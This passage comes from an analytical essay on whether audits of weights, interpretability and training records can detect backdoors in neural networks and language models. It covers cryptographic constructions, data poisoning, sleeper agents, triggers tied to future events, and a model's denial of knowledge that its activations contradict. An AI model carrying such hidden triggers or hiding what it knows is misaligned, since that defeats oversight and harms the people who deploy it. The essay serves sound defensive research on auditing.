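The Microsoft researchers report that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to examine a model's weights. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, told Help Net Security that reliable detection still requires comparing the weights with the originals. These edits change a few weight vectors a lot, whereas honest fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, so the edits stand out in the comparison.

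In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for the AI auditors. He also objects that catching experimental edits doesn't show the auditors could catch an attacker who designs around them. He is right that the claim is hard to assess without a false-positive rate.

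The comparison itself is a much stronger method, but the bank can use it only if it can get a trustworthy original.

### Could gradient descent build a cryptographic backdoor?

So far, every cryptographic backdoor has had a human designer. If ordinary training could produce one by accident, auditors would have to worry about models from honest developers too. There are good reasons to doubt that it could, and the clearest involves parities.

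Suppose the inputs are $n$ random values of $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of the inputs in some secret set $S$. A network $h_w$ learns from examples by reducing its squared error. For a single weight $w_i$, the only part of the average gradient that depends on $S$ is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{\partial h_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\prod_{j\in S}x_j\Big].$$

Apart from the factor $-2$, this is one of the Fourier coefficients of $\partial h_w/\partial w_i$. There are $2^n$ coefficients, one for each possible set, and their squares add up to the average of $(\partial h_w/\partial w_i)^2$. If that average is 1, a typical coefficient has size $2^{-n/2}$.

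With 100 inputs, this is about $10^{-15}$. The trainer would need around $2^{100}$ examples to distinguish such a small effect from the random variation between them. The gradients therefore contain practically the same information whichever set is secret, so gradient descent has no way to move towards it.

The argument doesn't hold if $S$ contains only three of the 100 inputs, because there are then just 161,700 possibilities and a typical coefficient is about 0.0025, which training can detect. It also assumes that the starting weights don't favour the secret set, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses those weights. Other methods can easily learn parities when the answers contain no errors, because solving linear equations reveals $S$. With errors in the answers, the task is closely related to LWE, and Kaneko's poisoning experiments failed to teach a rule of that kind.

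Even these examples assume that somebody supplies labelled triggers. Nobody does in honest training, which creates a second obstacle. The zero gradient that protects an existing signature check from further training also gives training no signal to build one. If a verification circuit somehow appeared by chance, nobody would hold the signing key, so nobody could activate the backdoor.

The statistically undetectable backdoor is a partial exception, because honest networks of that kind already contain vectors that could serve as keys, although nobody knows any of them.

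### Conditions an auditor can't stage

A trigger can be hard for an auditor to produce even without cryptography, for instance if it is an event that hasn't happened yet. ITPro reports a simple example from Microsoft, in which an agent turns malicious once the clock reaches 2027. An auditor can test for that by changing the date. But suppose a model used the news, the websites it visits and the messages it receives to detect whether some future event had really happened. The auditor would have to fake all of these consistently. The condition could be much easier to check than to produce, just as the factors of RSA-2048 are much easier to check than to find.

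Ordinary training could more plausibly produce this kind of trigger than a signature trigger. Models learn from data full of dates and events, and a rule about the state of the world doesn't require a secret parity. Such a rule might even apply to situations that never occurred in training.

A model trained before an event can recognise it only through features it has already learned. If those features are as crude as the ones in the "DEPLOYMENT" models, a rough imitation of the event might be enough to elicit the behaviour. This evidence comes from models fine-tuned on a simple string, so it is unclear how far it generalises. A more capable model might tell a staged event from a real one more reliably.

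In recent experiments, standard tests failed to elicit some trained backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is either a set of short strings scattered across a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes image models whose backdoor stays dormant until a customer adapts them to a task. Most of these models passed six published defences. Before adaptation, even the correct trigger worked only 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model.

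An auditor could adapt a copy of such a model the same way the customer does and test it, but she would still have to find the trigger. If the trigger is a future event, she can't create the real condition at all. But there is no proof in either case that the mechanism is hidden from someone who reads the weights. If a model contains a part that checks whether an event has happened, she might find that part without ever making the check succeed, though nobody has proved that she can. The evidence that training leaves readable traces comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, mostly with short, fixed triggers.

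## What the results imply for mechanistic auditing

Suppose the bank hires an interpretability researcher, someone who studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. She traces every pathway she can find in Snoogle's model and sees nothing suspicious. The theorems suggest an argument that this can't certify the model:

1. For some kinds of network, no efficient procedure can tell backdoored ones from clean ones.
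2. A mechanistic audit is an efficient procedure applied to a network's weights.
3. So no mechanistic audit can tell backdoored networks of those kinds from clean ones.
4. The bank's model might be of such a kind.
5. So a clean audit can't certify that the bank's model has no backdoor.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4, because the rest follows from them.

Premise 1 has the best support. As Collins and colleagues point out, no statistical defence can close the gap for these constructions unless the hardness assumption is false. The backdoor in a compressing first layer stays hidden without any assumption, though it leaves the auditor a small advantage. Running many different tests on one model doesn't help, because a program that runs a thousand tests and combines the results is still one efficient auditor.

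Human judgement doesn't obviously solve the problem either. If an experienced researcher could reliably pick out backdoored cosine networks, her judgements could be used to solve lattice problems that are believed to be hard.

### What auditors have besides the weights

Premise 2 is fairly accurate for people who download models. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that users have to judge it from its parameters alone. An auditor inside an AI company may also have the training data, random seeds, training records, original weights and the inputs that arrive after deployment.

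Access to the training data can help an auditor find poisoned examples, though not the cosine backdoor. But poisoned examples are hard to filter out. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, start from a finding that 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through, which is still only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

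Random seeds are more useful than they might seem. Snoogle can safely reveal the random numbers behind the cosine network, but the bank could insist that Snoogle generate them from a short seed with a standard public generator, so that Snoogle can choose only the seed. In the implementation by Collins and colleagues, about one honest weight vector in five fits a given key at the loosest tolerance. All 1,200 vectors would fit with probability

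$$0.2^{1200} \approx 10^{-839},$$

while a 256-bit seed has only about $10^{77}$ possible values. Unless the generator is badly flawed, almost certainly no seed produces a rigged layer, even if Snoogle can choose among an enormous number of keys. The auditor just has to regenerate the layer from the seed and compare.

An auditor can easily check a layer that training never changes, but if training adjusts every layer, she would have to repeat the whole run. Banerjee and Aarne warn that training usually doesn't give exactly the same result twice, so an auditor who fails to reproduce a model may struggle to rule out foul play. They suggest researching repeatable training and recording the weights, gradients, seeds and data at every step, though they expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a model with five trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 10 terabytes per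 step, or an exabyte over 100,000 steps.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points to the training process, without relying on cryptography. It concludes that defenders have more leverage over the training pipeline than over the finished model. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. The study used a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, with a meaningless trigger, and found that the most dangerous route for passing on the trait evades the audits a deployer would normally try.

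So premise 2 is false for a well-equipped auditor, but only if she can trust her extra evidence. A training log is weak evidence if Snoogle wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and cryptographically signed checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A signature shows that a checkpoint hasn't changed since it was signed, but the checkpoint could already have contained a backdoor. The auditor likewise needs a reason to believe that the original weights were clean.

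The bank can monitor live inputs without relying on Snoogle's honesty, but it would have to do so for as long as it uses the model. A clean audit before deployment was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Whether the bank's model could be one of them

The most serious objection to premise 4 is that no theorem shows that a language model trained in the ordinary way could contain an undetectable backdoor.

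How much a clean audit reassures a bank depends on who could have tampered with the model. Kaneko sorts backdoors by how information about the trigger reaches the model: through the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs optimised for the purpose, the random numbers used in training, or direct changes to the weights. The model could also receive a secret in its prompt or consult an outside service. Kaneko's theorem shows that a backdoor planted only through labels can't have cryptographic strength. An auditor who sees the prompt can read any secret in it. All known cryptographic backdoors use one of the other routes.

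An outsider who can only mislabel some training examples therefore can't plant a cryptographic backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main way to attack frontier models, so this result applies to a large part of the practical problem. It doesn't protect the bank, because Snoogle controls the random numbers and the weights.

Backdoors without cryptographic strength can still take a lot of work to analyse. Kaneko tested triggers made of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. A defender with correctly labelled examples could learn the rule from about as many examples as the attacker had needed. Kaneko then generated examples with a program that reconstructs triggers, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as using correctly labelled examples when the trigger had one or two strings. It took roughly three times as many examples for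 three to eight strings, and mostly failed for ten, even with 10,000 examples. The program was also given the response the attacker wanted, which a real auditor might not know. Kaneko stresses that the results concern reconstructing the rule, which is a separate task from detecting a backdoor.

Another objection is that the guarantees are asymptotic, and some networks in published experiments are probably too small to hide their backdoors. But Snoogle can use larger parameters, so an auditor who relies on this objection needs an attack that works at the size used in the model she is auditing.

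An unusual architecture would also be a warning sign. The bank could refuse models that contain an obfuscated circuit or a frozen random layer, though some sensible designs also use a frozen random layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to compressing matrices other than Gaussian ones. They find it remarkable that such an ordinary component has cryptographic properties. Cryptography normally depends on rigid arithmetic that neural networks can't easily perform, and small changes to a cryptographic design can destroy its security.

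The closest work on language models is by Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Kaneko classes the result as a backdoor that nobody can elicit, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody can detect it.

So for an ordinary language model, premise 4 is possible but unproven. The lack of a proof is weak evidence that the model is safe, because nobody can describe trained weights well enough to prove or disprove the premise.

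### Certificates and evidence

Even if all the premises hold, they rule out only a certificate. A clean audit can still make a backdoor less likely. How much less depends on how often backdoored and clean models pass:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{backdoored}]}{\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{clean}]}.$$

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a test flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. The bank learns almost nothing from this test, since a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.96% and a flag raises it to 1.04%.

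Now suppose every backdoor comes from poisoned data, and a test catches 95% of poisoned models but also flags 5% of clean ones. A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. A flag raises it to only 16%, because most flagged models are false alarms. The test is well worth running, although passing it doesn't certify that a model has no backdoor.

The second calculation is too optimistic if some backdoors are undetectable. Suppose that one backdoored model in ten has an undetectable backdoor and so passes the test as often as a clean model does. The probability of a backdoor after a pass is then about 0.15%, three times as high as in the second calculation, and undetectable backdoors account for about two thirds of it. Even a perfect test for poisoned models couldn't lower the probability below about 0.1%, because roughly that share of all models has an undetectable backdoor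 and no audit of the weights can reduce that risk.

Nobody knows what that share is. It is probably tiny today, since poisoning data is much easier than building a cryptographic backdoor. But it could grow if auditors became good at catching poisoned models, because a capable attacker would then have a reason to switch.

No backdoored model may ever receive a certificate, which is a stricter standard. If a share $p$ of clean models received one, an auditor could use it to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones with advantage $p$. When the auditor's advantage must be negligible, $p$ must be too, so an efficient auditor who never certifies a backdoored model must refuse to certify nearly all clean models.

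### What four kinds of audit can show

The table shows what weight statistics, trigger reconstruction, circuit tracing and comparison with a trusted original can reveal about each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction | Circuit tracing | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit | May reveal an unnatural block | Would require forging a signature | Finds the verifier and a way to recognise triggers | Shows the added circuit |
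| Cosine or ReLU layer | Nothing, under the hardness assumption | Finds only inputs that also fool clean networks | Nothing to isolate | No clean original exists |
| Obfuscated network | Show the obfuscation, but no backdoor | Finds only inputs that also fool clean networks | Shows the obfuscation, but no backdoor | Can't show whether the obfuscated copy has a backdoor |
| Compressing first layer | At most a small advantage | Can't match the planted vector, under the hardness assumption | At most a small advantage | No clean original exists |
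| Noise and a hidden direction | Nothing, within the theorem's range | Mean advantage of 0.12 for three programs | Nothing, within the theorem's range | Shows changed final layers, and probably the direction at the tested sizes |
| Amplified direction | Unknown, because nobody has measured how clean networks vary | Neural Cleanse found none of 16 target classes | Finds a direction that clean networks also have | Shows a changed output layer |
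| Poisoned data | No proof either way | Often works for short, fixed triggers | Can find parts that handle a known trigger | Shows that the weights changed, but not why |

Circuit tracing works best when the attacker has added a separate component to the network. Its success with the unobfuscated signature circuit is a poor measure of the method, because an attacker who expects a mechanistic audit would probably obfuscate the circuit.

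### Certifying robustness to adversarial examples

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to such certificates.

Suppose that a training procedure always returns perfectly robust classifiers, and that someone has an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example nearby, so a certifier that never approves a non-robust classifier must reject every backdoored one. If such a certifier were efficient and accepted a noticeable share of the honestly trained classifiers, it could be used to detect the backdoor, contradicting the assumption. An efficient certifier must therefore reject nearly all the honestly trained classifiers too, even though they are all robust. The same reasoning applies to any future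 robust training method for which an undetectable backdoor exists.

The signature construction can add an undetectable backdoor to a classifier trained by any method, provided the certifier can only query the classifier. A certifier that reads the weights could spot the signature circuit, unless honest suppliers obfuscate their networks. The cosine construction is less troubling for certifiers, because outsiders can already find adversarial examples for honest cosine networks, and a certifier would be right to reject those networks.

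The limit applies to certifying a network exactly as the supplier delivered it. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies the smoothed classifier instead of the original. An honest supplier might also deliver a proof of robustness worked out during training. The argument leaves open the possibility of checking such a proof, though it rules out finding one efficiently from the network alone.

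Certifying a network can be hard even if nobody has tampered with it. A short proof by after_egypt, in *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an unsigned web page, concerns networks with a single layer of ReLU units. The question is whether any input can push the output up to a given threshold. The proof uses the function

$$q(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1),$$

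which reaches its maximum of 1 only at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The sum of $q$ over $n$ inputs therefore reaches $n$ only if every input is $1$ or $-1$, which can stand for true and false. The network can then encode a logic puzzle. For the condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", it subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The output reaches $n$ exactly when some assignment satisfies all the conditions.

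This is 3SAT, a standard problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution in general. The proof is correct but covers only the worst case, and ordinarily trained networks may be much easier to analyse.

An objection on the same page is that the theorems about planted backdoors hardly matter, because many inputs already make modern models misbehave. This is a fair point about the cosine network, where an outsider can outdo the key holder, but it is less convincing for the signature backdoor, which gives Snoogle reliable control over every input and no one else any control.

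### What interpretability researchers make of it

Recent policy work treats interpretability as one security measure among several. Banerjee and Aarne combine it with protecting the computers used for training, checking the data, and monitoring the model after deployment. They also suggest that a government could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. They consider behavioural tests alone inadequate and write that white-box methods can often detect backdoors those tests miss.

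There is good reason to doubt tests of behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits rarely caught models fine-tuned to serve somebody's interests in narrow circumstances. The evidence for white-box methods is weaker than it looks, because the Anthropic sleeper-agent probe that Banerjee and Aarne cite works only when the prompt contains the trigger. They acknowledge that attackers could design backdoors to evade white-box methods too, and they recommend combining these methods with audits of the training data.

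Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can give strong guarantees, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks it would be extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit, because a researcher can't be sure she hasn't missed one. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to practical work that it can test on current models.

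Nanda still sees a role for interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. He told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Combining methods does add confidence when their mistakes are independent. If a model passes two independent tests that each catch 95% of backdoors with 5% false alarms, the probability that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.003%. But an undetectable backdoor passes every test of the weights about as often as a clean model does, so adding more such tests doesn't help. The portfolio needs evidence from outside the weights, such as the training process or live inputs.

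One reader of Nanda's essay suggested a way around the problem of missed circuits. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could reconstruct that part and run the reconstruction instead, leaving out the 0.1% where any deception would have to be. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

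The cosine network is an interesting test of this proposal because an auditor can understand all of it. The first layer should contain random numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the results. Even a complete reconstruction will include the backdoor if she copies Snoogle's numbers. If she instead draws new random numbers and retrains the last layer, she removes any backdoor without learning whether there was one.

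In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), which they now have to discover by trial and error. The 3SAT proof suggests that no efficient method can do this for every possible network, but a method that works for the models companies actually train wouldn't contradict any of the theorems.

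*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives perhaps the best argument for auditing models from the inside. A model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so an auditor should be able to extract the secret from the activations. In one example, which the researchers chose for clarity, a model generated a reply that it had no information about the user's gender, while its activations strongly indicated "female".

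Cryptography limits this argument. The signature circuit doesn't contain the signing key, and under the hardness assumption, no efficient method can recover the cosine network's key from its weights. The argument is stronger for facts a model uses in its ordinary answers, as in the gender example.

*What progress have we made on automated auditing?*, a question posted on an online forum, applies the 2022 theorems directly to audits of a model's internals. The post argues in reply that something can be impossible in theory and difficult on toy models but still work in practice. This is a reasonable response for ordinary training, and later results on poisoned language models support it. It is less reassuring when a supplier chooses a construction because of the theorems. The post also mentions a 2023 contest in which entrants did little better than chance at extracting planted triggers.

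Another essay, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, uses the 2022 theorems to argue for mechanistic interpretability as a security measure. It compares neural networks to a backdoor that Ken Thompson described in 1984. He showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it adds the backdoor whenever it compiles a login program. The altered compiler also adds this behaviour to any new compiler it produces. Programmers can then read all their source code and find nothing wrong, but a skilled reverse engineer can still find the backdoor in the machine code.

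The essay concludes that an inherent risk remains until researchers can fully reverse-engineer neural networks and steer what they do. That conclusion fits the signature circuit, which an auditor can find by reading the network, but not the cosine network, where the auditor can already see what every part does and still can't tell whether Snoogle has a key.
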